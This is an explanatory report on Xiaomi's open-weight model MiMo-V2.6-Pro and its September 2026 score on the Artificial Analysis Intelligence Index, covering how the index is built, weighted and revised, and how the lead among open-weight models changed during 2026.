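# MiMo-V2.6-Pro's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and its rivals, September 2026

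## What MiMo-V2.6-Pro is and what was measured

MiMo-V2.6-Pro is a large language model that Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of smartphones and electric cars, released on 21 September 2026. It is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters and run it on their own machines. It scored 46 on version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of ten tests run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. That was the highest score of any open-weight model at the time, as Franzen reported on the day of the release in *'Better than DeepSeek'* (2026).

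Xiaomi reported a slightly more exact score of 46.32, according to Dotson in *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable, because Artificial Analysis changes the tests from time to time. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* dates the announcement of version 4.3 to 7 September, two weeks before the model came out. Artificial Analysis' page for the model gives the same score of 46 under version 4.3.2.

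### What "#1 of 114" means

Artificial Analysis ranks MiMo-V2.6-Pro first among 114 open-weight models with more than 150 billion parameters (shown as "#1 / 114"). The whole index listed 674 models at that point, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2.6-Pro Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, and several proprietary models, whose developers keep the parameters private and sell access, scored higher. These included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both at about 53, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, at about 51, according to 凤凰网's *罗福莉带小米登顶全球开源榜首！大规模RL立功，斩杀Grok 4.7* (2026).

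The class rules are these:

| Kind of model | Models that Artificial Analysis ranks it against |
|---|---|
| Open-weight | Open-weight models of the same size class: up to 4 billion parameters, 4 to 40 billion, 40 to 150 billion, or above 150 billion |
| Proprietary | Proprietary and open-weight models in the same price band: below $0.15, $0.15 to $1, or above $1 per million tokens |
| Reasoning | Reasoning and non-reasoning models |
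| Non-reasoning | Non-reasoning models only |

An open-weight model's class rank compares it only with other open-weight models, while a proprietary model's class rank includes both kinds. The price bands use a blended price that weights input to output three to one. Xiaomi charges $0.435 per million input tokens and $0.87 per million output tokens, for a blended price of about $0.54. If Xiaomi had kept the parameters private, the model would have been ranked against both open and closed models in the middle price band. Its first place among 114 models doesn't show where it would have ranked in that group.

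The class also excludes open-weight models with 150 billion parameters or fewer, so MiMo-V2.6-Pro ranks first among all open-weight models only if none of the smaller ones scored above 46. Franzen reports that it does rank first among all of them, and TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning* (2026) attributes the same claim to Xiaomi.

The totals include a separate entry for each setting in which Artificial Analysis tests a release, so one release can take up several places on the list. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists five "models" for that release, and Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2.5-Pro vs Claude Sonnet 4.6* lists two for Xiaomi's previous flagship, one with reasoning and one without. The 114 entries therefore likely represent considerably fewer releases. The median score in the class was 18, so many of the entries are also weak by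 the standards of September 2026.

### What kind of test the index is

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed rule for scoring the results. The Intelligence Index is a composite benchmark, which combines the scores from several benchmarks into one number. A single number is convenient, but two models with the same total can have different strengths. For example, one may be better at programming and the other at recalling facts. Artificial Analysis calls the index a more useful synthesis than any other existing metric, but acknowledges that it "may not apply directly to every use case".

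Artificial Analysis describes the index as primarily text-based and in English in its methodology for version 5.0.1, a later version than the one behind the score of 46. Some of the tests include images for models that accept them, but the firm measures speech input and performance in other languages separately. A score on the index is therefore poor evidence of how well MiMo-V2.6-Pro follows a recorded conversation or works in Chinese.

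In some of the component tests, the model answers a question and a grader checks the answer. Others are agentic benchmarks, in which the model uses tools over many steps, such as AA-Briefcase, which Artificial Analysis built itself. Each AA-Briefcase scenario is a business project that runs over several simulated weeks, with source files such as spreadsheets, emails, interview transcripts and exported chat logs. The model gets a task and a sealed-off computer with no internet connection. It has up to 500 turns to run commands and write code, and it must submit finished files. Graders then check those files against a list of pass-or-fail criteria and compare them with other models' submissions for depth of analysis and presentation.

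Benchmarks also differ in whether their questions are public. Public questions and answers can end up in a model's training data, by accident or design, and the model may then score well by recall. A private test set guards against this because its owner doesn't publish the questions or answers. AutomationBench-AA, another agentic test in the index, uses 657 unpublished tasks in simulated versions of office software such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. A program checks the state of the simulated software at the end of each task. The model gets credit for the share of objectives it completed, but no credit if it broke something it should have left alone.

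Even if the test is secret, developers who know which kinds of task a popular index contains can train for them, and scores then rise faster than general ability does. Micah Hill-Smith, one of the founders of Artificial Analysis, raised this problem in a podcast interview, Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026). His example was competition mathematics, at which models had become exceptional without a matching gain in everyday usefulness. The only remedy he knew of was to keep building new tests.

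### Who runs the index

Hill-Smith, the chief executive, and George Cameron, the chief product officer, founded Artificial Analysis, which is based in San Francisco. It began as a side project in 2023. Hill-Smith was building a legal research assistant and repeatedly had to work out which model was good enough for each part, and at what speed and cost. Almost nobody was comparing models independently. The website launched in January 2024, and two years later the company had just over 20 employees.

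Artificial Analysis's founders decided early on to run every test themselves because developers used different procedures to produce their published scores. In the interview, Hill-Smith gave the example of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Google put 32 worked examples into the prompt for each topic to report a better result than OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark. Artificial Analysis gives all models the same instructions and no examples. It also repeats tests, since a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Hill-Smith said the firm aims for an index score accurate to within one point either way, at 95% confidence. That margin is too wide to settle a one-point lead, and the nearest open-weight rival in Xiaomi's own comparison scored 45.

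Artificial Analysis publishes its rankings for free. It earns money from businesses that subscribe to its reports and advice on choosing AI systems, and from AI companies that pay for private testing of their products. Hill-Smith says "no one pays to be on the website", and Cameron described the private work as quite separate from the published benchmarks. However, the company's customers overlap with the firms it ranks, and it invites model developers to contact it about "private benchmarking and launch support". A developer can therefore be a paying client without having paid for its place in the rankings.

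Developers also sometimes give Artificial Analysis early access to a model through a private connection. A developer could cheat by putting a stronger model behind that connection than the one it sells. Hill-Smith said the firm guards against this by opening accounts under other names and running the same tests on the public service. It tells developers in advance that it does this, and he said none has objected, because each wants assurance that its competitors cannot cheat either.

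These safeguards sound sensible, but the evidence for them is mostly what the founders told a friendly interviewer. Artificial Analysis' *The benchmark of AI* lists Shawn Wang, the podcast's host, among the company's investors. With an open-weight model, outsiders can also check the results by downloading the same parameters and repeating the public tests, which they can't do with GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. They still have to trust Artificial Analysis for the private tests.

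### Xiaomi's MiMo team

Xiaomi launched its first MiMo model in April 2025, according to Ngo in *Chinese AI prodigy Luo Fuli leaves DeepSeek for Xiaomi* (2025), and that November Luo Fuli confirmed that she had joined the company to lead the MiMo team. Luo studied computer science at Beijing Normal University and computational linguistics at Peking University. Before joining Xiaomi, she worked at the investment firm High-Flyer and its AI company DeepSeek (Tech Buzz China, 2026). At DeepSeek she worked on R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous, according to heise's *Xiaomi's new AI model*.

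Her group is small for the field. The Standard's *Xiaomi open sources MiMo V25 Pro model under MIT license topping benchmarks* reports that it has 100 people and hardly any hierarchy, while 凤凰网 describes a team of several dozen behind V2.6. The lower number may include only people who worked on training V2.6.

The score of 46 applies only to the Pro model in the V2.6 family. Xiaomi released two other models on the same day: MiMo-V2.6-Flash, which is smaller and cheaper, and Pro-UltraSpeed, a variant of Pro that Xiaomi says produces output up to 20 times faster.

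### The model

Language models read and write in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. Developers usually charge by the token. They also use tokens to measure a model's context window, the amount of material it can take into account at once, including the user's documents, the conversation so far and its own output. MiMo-V2.6-Pro has a window of one million tokens, which Artificial Analysis equates to about 1,500 A4 pages. The model accepts text, images, speech and video, and answers only in text.

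Dotson gives operating a computer as an example of agentic work where mixed inputs are useful. A model can read its instructions, look at a screenshot or video of the screen, and decide what to do next without needing a second model to describe the picture in words.

The version of MiMo-V2.6-Pro that scored 46 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In these steps it can try an approach, find an error and start again. This tends to raise scores on hard problems, but it also produces many more tokens, which the customer pays for.

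MiMo-V2.6-Pro is near the top of the open-weight range in size. It has 1.02 trillion parameters, of which 42 billion are active for any one token, according to ClawBeat's *Xiaomi's affordable flagship AI leads the open models* (2026). Only some are active because the model uses a mixture-of-experts design, whereas an ordinary network uses every parameter to process every token. In a mixture-of-experts network, many of the layers consist of separate sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token.

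The predecessor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, gives an idea of the proportions. It has 384 experts and uses eight of them, about 2%, for each token, according to *MiMo V2.5 Pro* from vLLM, a free program for running language models. The active share of all parameters is higher, about 4%, because some parts of the network process every token. The model can therefore store as much as a trillion parameters allow, while the computation per token is closer to that of a much smaller model.

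Xiaomi gives the same two parameter counts, 1.02 trillion and 42 billion, for MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which scored 26 on version 4.3 of the index. MiMo-V2.6-Pro's 20-point gain over that model therefore did not come from a larger network.

### What the license permits

Xiaomi published the model under the permissive MIT license. When Xiaomi released the V2.5 models under the same license, its *v2.5 open sourced* explained that users may use them commercially, train them further and fine-tune them without asking for permission. (Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little more on one's own material to fit it to a particular job.) Users may also pass on copies or modified versions, but they have to include the copyright notice and license text with any copy, and they get no warranty.

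Other open-weight models come with more conditions. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, released its Kimi K2 models under a modified MIT license, which the programmer Willison, in *6 posts tagged "artificial-analysis"*, called "not quite open source". Even the plain MIT license covers only what a developer chooses to publish, so a company can release a model's parameters and say little about its training data. Artificial Analysis therefore keeps a separate Openness Index, in which it grades access to the parameters and the license separately from disclosure of the training data.

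Few people could run MiMo-V2.6-Pro at home. According to the vLLM guide, its predecessor, which has the same number of parameters, requires eight of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips. Xiaomi distributes most of that model at one byte per parameter, so the parameters alone fill about a terabyte of memory. Being able to download MiMo-V2.6-Pro is most useful to companies that own or rent such hardware, particularly, as Franzen notes, those whose rules restrict the use of servers in China. They can use the model without sending Xiaomi any data or paying it anything.

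## January to August 2026: the changing lead among open-weight models

Moonshot and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, traded the lead among open-weight models from January to August 2026. Xiaomi shared it for about seven weeks in the spring.

Developers often start selling a model through an API (a paid online interface) before they publish its weights (its parameters), and the model isn't open-weight until they do. In the table, each lead therefore starts when the weights were released, except in the first two rows, which give a date by which the model was already ahead.

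| From | Leading open-weight model | Score | Best proprietary model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 29 January | Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 47 (v4.0) | GPT-5.2, 51 | 4 |
| By 20 March | GLM-5 (Z.ai) | 50 (v4.0) | Claude Opus 4.6, 53, at GLM-5's launch | 3 |
| 20 April | Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 54 (v4.0) | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all 57 | 3 |
| Late April | Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro (Xiaomi) | 54 (v4.0) | GPT-5.5, 60 | 6 |
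| 16 June | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 51 (v4.1) | Claude Opus 4.8, about 56 | about 5 |
| About 27 July | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 57 (v4.1), then 60 (v4.1.1) | Claude Opus 5, 63 (v4.1.1) | 3 |
| 28 August | Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 60 (v4.1.1) | Claude Opus 5, 63 | 3 |

### January to March: Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5

Version 4.0 of the index came into use in January. Xiaomi's best model was then MiMo-V2-Flash, which Artificial Analysis dates to 16 December 2025. It has 309 billion parameters, 15 billion active, and an MIT license. It scored 66 at release but only 41 on version 4.0, probably mostly because the new version's tests were harder. The score of 66 comes from an Artificial Analysis post reproduced by the cryptocurrency exchange OKX.

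A score of 41 was respectable in January. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen 3 Max Thinking Benchmarks and Analysis* (2026), published on 29 January, lists Z.ai's GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek V3.2 at 42. By then, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was well ahead at 47.

Z.ai regained the lead among open-weight models with GLM-5, which scored 50. *GLM-5 Scales Up* reports that it trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by three points and GPT-5.2 by one at launch. By 20 March, the gap to proprietary models had widened with the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a copy of the rankings from June by the consultancy MEO Advisors, lists them at 56.8 and 57.2, about seven points above GLM-5.

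Xiaomi's next model, MiMo-V2-Pro, scored 49, one point less than GLM-5. Xiaomi had not released its weights as of 20 March, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2-Pro* (2026). Even with its weights released, the model would have ranked second among open-weight models, though a one-point difference is within the index's margin of error. MiMo-V2-Pro was slightly ahead of GLM-5 on GDPval-AA, a test of office and professional tasks, with an Elo rating of 1426 to GLM-5's 1406. These ratings are based on pairwise comparisons of models' work.

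MiMo-V2-Pro was also the first Xiaomi model with over a trillion parameters, a size the company has kept since. Before the launch, users could try an early version, released anonymously as Hunter Alpha. Xiaomi announced that the finished model ranked eighth in the world and second in China on the index. Artificial Analysis put it tenth in the world, perhaps because its ranking counts variants of a release separately.

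### April to June: Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April with a score of 54. According to Open Source For You's *Kimi K2.6 Pushes Open-Weights AI To Within Three Points Of Frontier Models*, the next-best open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.1, three points behind. Z.ai had therefore held the lead until that day, with either GLM-5.1 or the model it updated.

Kimi K2.6 made its seven-point gain without a larger network. Like Kimi K2.5, it has a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026) points to better results on agentic tasks and a drop in the hallucination rate from 65% to 39%. This rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one.

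The weights were on the model-sharing site Hugging Face under a modified MIT license. The modification requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to credit the model, according to *Kimi K2.6 Challenges Open-Weights Champs*.

Kimi K2.6 led alone for about a week. Xiaomi began public testing of MiMo-V2.5-Pro on 23 April and released the weights a few days later under the plain MIT license. MiMo-V2.5-Pro also scored 54, tying Kimi K2.6. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a larger model with 1.6 trillion parameters, came third with 52, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). At the time, the ten highest-scoring open-weight models all came from Chinese developers.

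On 20 April, Kimi K2.6 was three points behind the best proprietary model. Ten days later it was six points behind, because OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, which scored 60. The gap was still much smaller than a year earlier, when the best open-weight model was DeepSeek V3 0324. Artificial Analysis gives DeepSeek's model a score of 22, against 35 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

On some individual tests, the gap was wider than the six points in the average. On CritPt, a test of research-level physics problems, the three leading open-weight models scored 4% to 12%, while GPT-5.5 scored 27%. On a set of hard programming tasks in a command-line terminal, the open-weight models scored 43% to 46%, and GPT-5.5 scored 61%.

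By 7 June the gap had grown again. MEO Advisors lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 61.4 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro at 53.8, a difference of 7.6 points.

The next candidate for the lead was MiniMax-M3, from the Chinese developer MiniMax, with a score of 55. Artificial Analysis wrote in *MiniMax-M3* (2026) on 8 June that the model would lead only "once the weights are released", and MiniMax planned to release them within about ten days. Z.ai released a stronger model during that period, so MiniMax-M3 led for about a week at most, if at all.

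### June and July: GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

That stronger model was GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active. Its weights are under the MIT license, and the research firm SemiAnalysis dates their release to 16 June. GLM-5.2 ranked first among open-weight models on version 4.1 of the index, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*.

GLM-5.2 scored 51 on version 4.1 of the index, seven points ahead of the April leader, Kimi K2.6. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored 44 on that version. Their earlier scores of 54 and 52 were on version 4.0 and are not directly comparable. GLM-5.2 kept the lead for about six weeks.

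Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored it 57 the next day, six points above GLM-5.2. This placed Moonshot third among all developers, behind Anthropic with Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI with GPT-5.6 Sol. Unlike Kimi K2.6, K3 was much larger than its predecessor, with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active.

Kimi K3's biggest gains were in agentic work. Its rating on the second version of GDPval-AA was 1668, up from 1190 for Kimi K2.6. It came first among all models on AutomationBench-AA and second on AA-Briefcase, the two private agentic tests described in the previous section. Neither result counted towards its index score of 57, because Artificial Analysis had not yet added those tests. On a knowledge test, Kimi K3 answered 46% of questions correctly, up from 33% for Kimi K2.6, but its hallucination rate rose from 39% to 51%.

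Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that Moonshot, at launch, said it would release Kimi K3's weights on 27 July. Moonshot has since released them. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* lists the weights as available on Hugging Face and names 11 companies that offer the model.

The highest-scoring proprietary model changed between Kimi K3's launch and the date promised for the release of its weights. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* shows Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at the top of version 4.1 of the index by 24 July.

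### August: Qwen3.8 Max and GLM-5.3

Kimi K3 faced two challengers in August, one from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, and one from Z.ai. The three models compare as follows:

| | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8 Max | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Moonshot | Alibaba | Z.ai |
| Launch | 16 July | 2 August | 14 August |
| Weights | Promised for 27 July | 12 August | 28 August |
| Total parameters | 2.8 trillion | 2.4 trillion | 753 billion |
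| Active parameters | 104 billion | 95 billion | 40 billion |
| License | Moonshot's own | Alibaba's own | Z.ai's own |
| Score at launch | 57 (v4.1) | 56 (v4.1) | 60 (v4.1.1) |

Qwen3.8 Max never led. At launch it scored one point less than Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher*. It scored ten points more than Alibaba's previous flagship, Qwen3.7 Max, and much of the improvement was in longer agentic work. On GDPval-AA it took 64 steps per task, up from 14 for Qwen3.7 Max.

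The score of 56 also may not belong to an open-weight model. Alibaba released the weights of a reduced version, which accepts only text and has a context window of 262,000 tokens. The version it sells through its API also accepts images and video and has a window of about a million tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)* classifies a September update of the API version as proprietary. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B*, the entry for the downloadable version, gives no index score. The two versions may perform similarly on text, but the shorter window could hurt the downloadable one on long agentic tasks, where the record of earlier steps keeps growing.

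Alibaba also released a much smaller model, Qwen3.8 27B, with full capabilities and a standard open-source license. Willison (2026) noted on 17 August, in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, that it scored one point less than GLM-5.2, which had led all open-weight models two months earlier and has about 28 times as many parameters.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 caught up with Kimi K3 at 60, three points behind Claude Opus 5, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Kimi K3 had risen from 57 without a new release. On 6 August, Artificial Analysis released version 4.1.1 of the index, which changed the models that grade some answers and updated one test. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8 Max each gained two points at about the same time, so the new version probably caused all three increases.

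GLM-5.3 has the same architecture and number of parameters as GLM-5.2. Z.ai improved the model only through further training, mostly on long programming and agentic tasks, which raised its score on version 4.1.1 of the index by seven points.

Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks because the model had become better than planned at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Z.ai reported that the model scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on protected software, compared with 24.4 for GLM-5.2. The company used the delay to run safety tests with outside security partners before releasing weights it couldn't take back once people had downloaded them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned on 17 August that open-weight models with such skills would make cyberattacks a considerably greater threat.

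Z.ai released the GLM-5.3 weights on 28 August, according to Cornelißen (2026). His article, *GLM-5.3*, gives 217 gigabytes as the minimum memory for running the model. That allows only about 2.3 bits for each of its 753 billion parameters, so the figure must refer to a heavily compressed copy. Compression usually reduces accuracy somewhat, and such a copy might not reach 60 on the Intelligence Index.

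The new license lets companies use the model commercially. Only those with annual revenue above $10 billion must go through a security review before offering it to others as a service, according to 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026).

Alibaba's terms affect smaller businesses too. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, a company needs a separate license if it earns more than $50 million a year from a model service or coding assistant built on Qwen3.8 Max. Kimi K3's license also restricts some commercial use. By September, MiMo-V2.6-Pro's plain MIT license was unusual among the top open-weight models, although such licenses had been common among them in the spring.

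### Who led before 21 September

Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 shared the lead on the last scores before Artificial Analysis revised the index on 7 September. Kimi K3 had led alone for about a month, from the release of its weights until GLM-5.3 joined it on 28 August. Z.ai had advertised GLM-5.3 as joint first since mid-August, but for the first two weeks only the company and its partners could download it.

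Both models scored 60 after rounding, so either could have been slightly better on these tests. Those scores cannot be compared with MiMo-V2.6-Pro's 46, because the September revision lowered scores for all models.

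## Early September 2026: how the index was revised and how a score is computed

Artificial Analysis revised the Intelligence Index twice, releasing version 4.2 on 4 September and version 4.3 on 7 September, two weeks before Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro. The firm had been working on version 5 for months and brought some of the planned changes forward. In its announcement of version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) said it had held back updates to keep the index stable during recent model launches, but that the best models were now improving too quickly for it to wait.

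Two small revisions followed in September. In version 4.3.1 the firm replaced the AI models that compare submissions on two of the tests, and in version 4.3.2 it changed how it calculates the Elo ratings on those two tests. The ten tests and their weights stayed the same.

### What changed after June

The starting point is version 4.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced on 16 June to put more weight on agentic work. The table shows each test's weight in percent.

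| Test | v4.1 (June) | v4.2 (4 September) | v4.3 (7 September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | – | 15 | 15 |
| GDPval-AA | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| τ³-Banking | 14 | 5 | – |
| AutomationBench-AA | – | – | 5 |
| Terminal-Bench | 16 (edition 2.1) | 10 (edition 2.1) | 10 (edition 4.0) |
| SciCode | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| AA-Omniscience | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| GDP.pdf | – | 10 | 10 |
| AA-LCR | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12 | 10 | 10 |
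| CritPt | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| GPQA Diamond | 6 | – | – |

One reason for the changes was saturation, where the best models all score so close to the maximum that a test no longer separates them. The firm removed GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, in version 4.2 for this reason. It had already dropped IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, for the same reason in June.

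Version 4.3 made the agentic tests harder and broader. Artificial Analysis replaced τ³-Banking with AutomationBench-AA, which covers more kinds of business software. In τ³-Banking, the model acts as a bank's customer-support agent and has to find the right rule among about 700 policy documents. The firm also moved to a new edition of Terminal-Bench with harder tasks, clearer instructions and different limits on time and computing power.

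The other reason was gaming, in which developers train their models for the tests. The share of the index that uses private questions or answers rose to 40% in version 4.2 and 45% in version 4.3. The firm said 40% was double the share in version 4.1. The published weights for version 4.1 give 18%, from AA-Omniscience and CritPt, so the firm seems to have rounded up to 20%. Most of the increase came from AA-Briefcase, and the rest came from AutomationBench-AA and higher weights for the two older private tests.

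Tests and new editions of tests that were not in the index on 3 September made up 40% of the weight in version 4.3. The firm also fixed two older tests in version 4.2. It corrected 16 answer keys in AA-LCR and raised the time limit for SciCode programs from 60 to 300 seconds, because some correct programs had failed for being too slow.

### The ten tests

The ten tests fall into four categories. The details of tasks and grading below come mostly from *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis' description of its methods.

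| Category | Test | Size | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents (30%) | AA-Briefcase | 91 tasks in 4 scenarios | AI judges, with a checklist and comparisons |
| | GDPval-AA | Tasks from 44 occupations | AI judges, with comparisons |
| | AutomationBench-AA | 657 tasks | Program |
| Coding (20%) | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 tasks | Program |
| | SciCode | Scientific programming problems in several steps | Program |
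| General (30%) | AA-Omniscience | 6,000 questions | AI grader with the correct answer |
| | GDP.pdf | 100 tasks | AI judge, with a checklist |
| | AA-LCR | 100 questions | AI grader with the correct answer |
| Scientific reasoning (20%) | Humanity's Last Exam | 2,158 questions | AI grader with the correct answer |
| | CritPt | 70 problems | Program |

#### Agents

AA-Briefcase, the set of simulated business projects described in the first section, has two to five tasks per simulated week. The tasks build on one another, but a model does each one in a separate run and never sees its own earlier work. For later weeks, every model may get the same finished files from earlier tasks. This keeps an early mistake from ruining later tasks, but it also makes the test easier than a real project, where people have to deal with the consequences of their own earlier decisions.

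Artificial Analysis combines a model's results for the checklist, depth of analysis and presentation into one Elo rating. To do that, it turns the checklist results into simulated head-to-head matches between models.

GDPval-AA uses tasks that OpenAI published to represent office and professional work in the main sectors of the US economy. The model has up to 250 turns to produce documents, slides or spreadsheets, and it can search the web and run code. An AI judge then picks the better of two anonymous submissions for the same task, or calls a tie.

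AutomationBench-AA comes from Zapier, a company that makes software for automating office work. The tasks cover finance, human resources, marketing, operations, sales and support, and a model has up to 50 turns for each. The score is fairly generous because a model can get partial credit for an unfinished task. GPT-6 Astra led with 68.5% when Artificial Analysis announced version 4.3, but it completed only 41.6% of the tasks without breaking anything.

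#### Coding

Terminal-Bench 4.0 tests models on jobs done through a command-line terminal, such as system administration, data processing, computer security and training other models. Researchers at Stanford University and the Laude Institute developed it with open-source contributors. Artificial Analysis runs each task three times, with a limit of 500 steps, and a model gets credit only if its work passes every check. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 59.1%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 52.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 39.9%.

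SciCode consists of scientific computing problems that a model solves in Python, one step at a time. The prompt includes background material written by scientists, so the model needs less scientific knowledge of its own. The model gets credit for each step it solves, even if it doesn't solve the whole problem.

#### General

AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge on 42 topics in fields such as business, health, law and software engineering, and models may decline to answer. Accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly, counts for 10% of the index. Another 5% depends on the hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis subtracts from 100% so that higher is better. A model that declined every question would score zero for accuracy but still gain five points on the index for not hallucinating.

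GDP.pdf, from the data company Surge AI, tests whether a model can answer professional questions about long documents. The 100 tasks cover 4,592 pages and have 1,275 criteria, or about 13 per task. Artificial Analysis runs each task five times and counts an attempt as a pass only if it meets every criterion, so scores are low. A model that met each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass about a quarter of its attempts. When Artificial Analysis added the test to the index, GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 33.2%.

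AA-LCR tests reasoning across several documents, such as company reports, legal texts and government consultations. Each question comes with about 100,000 tokens of material, so a model needs a context window of at least 128,000 tokens to get a score.

#### Scientific reasoning

Humanity's Last Exam comes from the Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation, and Scale AI, a data company. Its expert-level questions cover mathematics, the natural sciences and, despite the category's name, the humanities. The creators selected questions partly by testing them on the models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Artificial Analysis therefore warns against comparing those models with later ones on this test, but this does not affect comparisons among the models of September 2026.

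CritPt consists of unpublished, research-level physics problems. More than 50 physicists wrote them, according to VentureBeat, which compares the problems to warm-up exercises a professor might give a junior graduate student. Models answer with a number, a formula or a short program, and the CritPt team's server checks the answer. Artificial Analysis runs each problem five times.

CritPt also had the most doubtful questions of any test in September. Artificial Analysis marks it "Under review" on its page for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, and the physicists later corrected errors and unclear statements in the problems. A tenth of the score of 46 depends on the uncorrected problems.

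### How ten results become one score

To calculate the index, Artificial Analysis puts each result on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplies it by the test's weight, adds up the products and multiplies the sum by 100:

Index = 100 × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₁s₁₁)

Here s is a result, w is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. There are eleven terms for ten tests because AA-Omniscience has two results.

Most results are already percentages. The exceptions are AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA, for which the firm converts the Elo rating:

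s = (Elo − 500) / 2000

A rating of 1812, for example, becomes (1812 − 500) / 2000 = 0.656, or 65.6%. A rating of 500 or less counts as 0, and a rating of 2500 or more counts as 1. Claude Fable 5 led GDPval-AA in June with a rating of 1818, or about 66%.

If a model solves six or seven more of the 66 tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0, it gains about ten percentage points on that test. If its other scores stay the same, a ten-point gain raises its index score by 0.10 × 10 = 1 point. The same gain would add 1.5 points to the index score on AA-Briefcase and half a point on AA-LCR. On AA-Briefcase, ten percentage points correspond to 200 Elo points. Under the standard Elo formula, a model with a 200-point lead should win about 76% of its comparisons.

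Real gains on AA-Briefcase can therefore look small in the index. Artificial Analysis called GPT-6 Astra's lead of about 85 Elo points over GPT-5.6 Sol on that test a substantial gain, but it added only about 0.6 points to the index. Astra's lead of 19.2 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 added 1.9 points.

A converted Elo rating also means something different from a pass rate, though the formula adds the two as if they were the same kind of quantity. A model with 25% on Terminal-Bench solved a quarter of the tasks. In June, the firm set human experts' performance on GDPval-AA at 1000 Elo, so 25% on that test meant doing about as well as the experts.

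The zero point of an Elo scale is also set by convention, because comparisons only show how far apart two models are. The firm therefore has to assign a rating to a reference model. For AA-Briefcase, this is GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort, rated 1000. For GDPval-AA, the firm switched to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, rated 1600, in version 4.3.2. If a new reference raised every GDPval-AA rating by 100, every model would gain half a point on the index without any change in its work. To keep scores stable between revisions, Artificial Analysis freezes a model's AA-Briefcase rating for the index when it adds the model.

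### Why scores fell

MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Xiaomi's previous flagship, scored 54 on version 4.0 in April, 42 on version 4.1 by June and 26 on version 4.3 in September, according to Artificial Analysis. The score of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash fell faster. It was 59 at the model's release on 2 September, and Franzen gives it as 41 less than three weeks later. Both models' scores fell because the tests had become harder.

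| Model | Score before September's revisions | Score on v4.3 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 (v4.1.1) | 41 | 18 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 42 (v4.1) | 26 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 (v4.1.1) | 51 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 (v4.1) | 50 | 10 |

Part of the drop is easy to trace. A model that answered 90% of the GPQA Diamond questions correctly got 5.4 index points from that test, which had a weight of 6%. GDP.pdf has a weight of 10%, but the best model on it got only 3.3 points.

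The drops vary too much from model to model for a simple conversion of scores between versions. Gemini 3.8 Flash was four points behind Claude Opus 5 before the revisions and ten behind afterwards. Even the order of two models can change. MiMo-V2.5-Pro was two points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro on version 4.0 in April but two points behind on version 4.1 in June.

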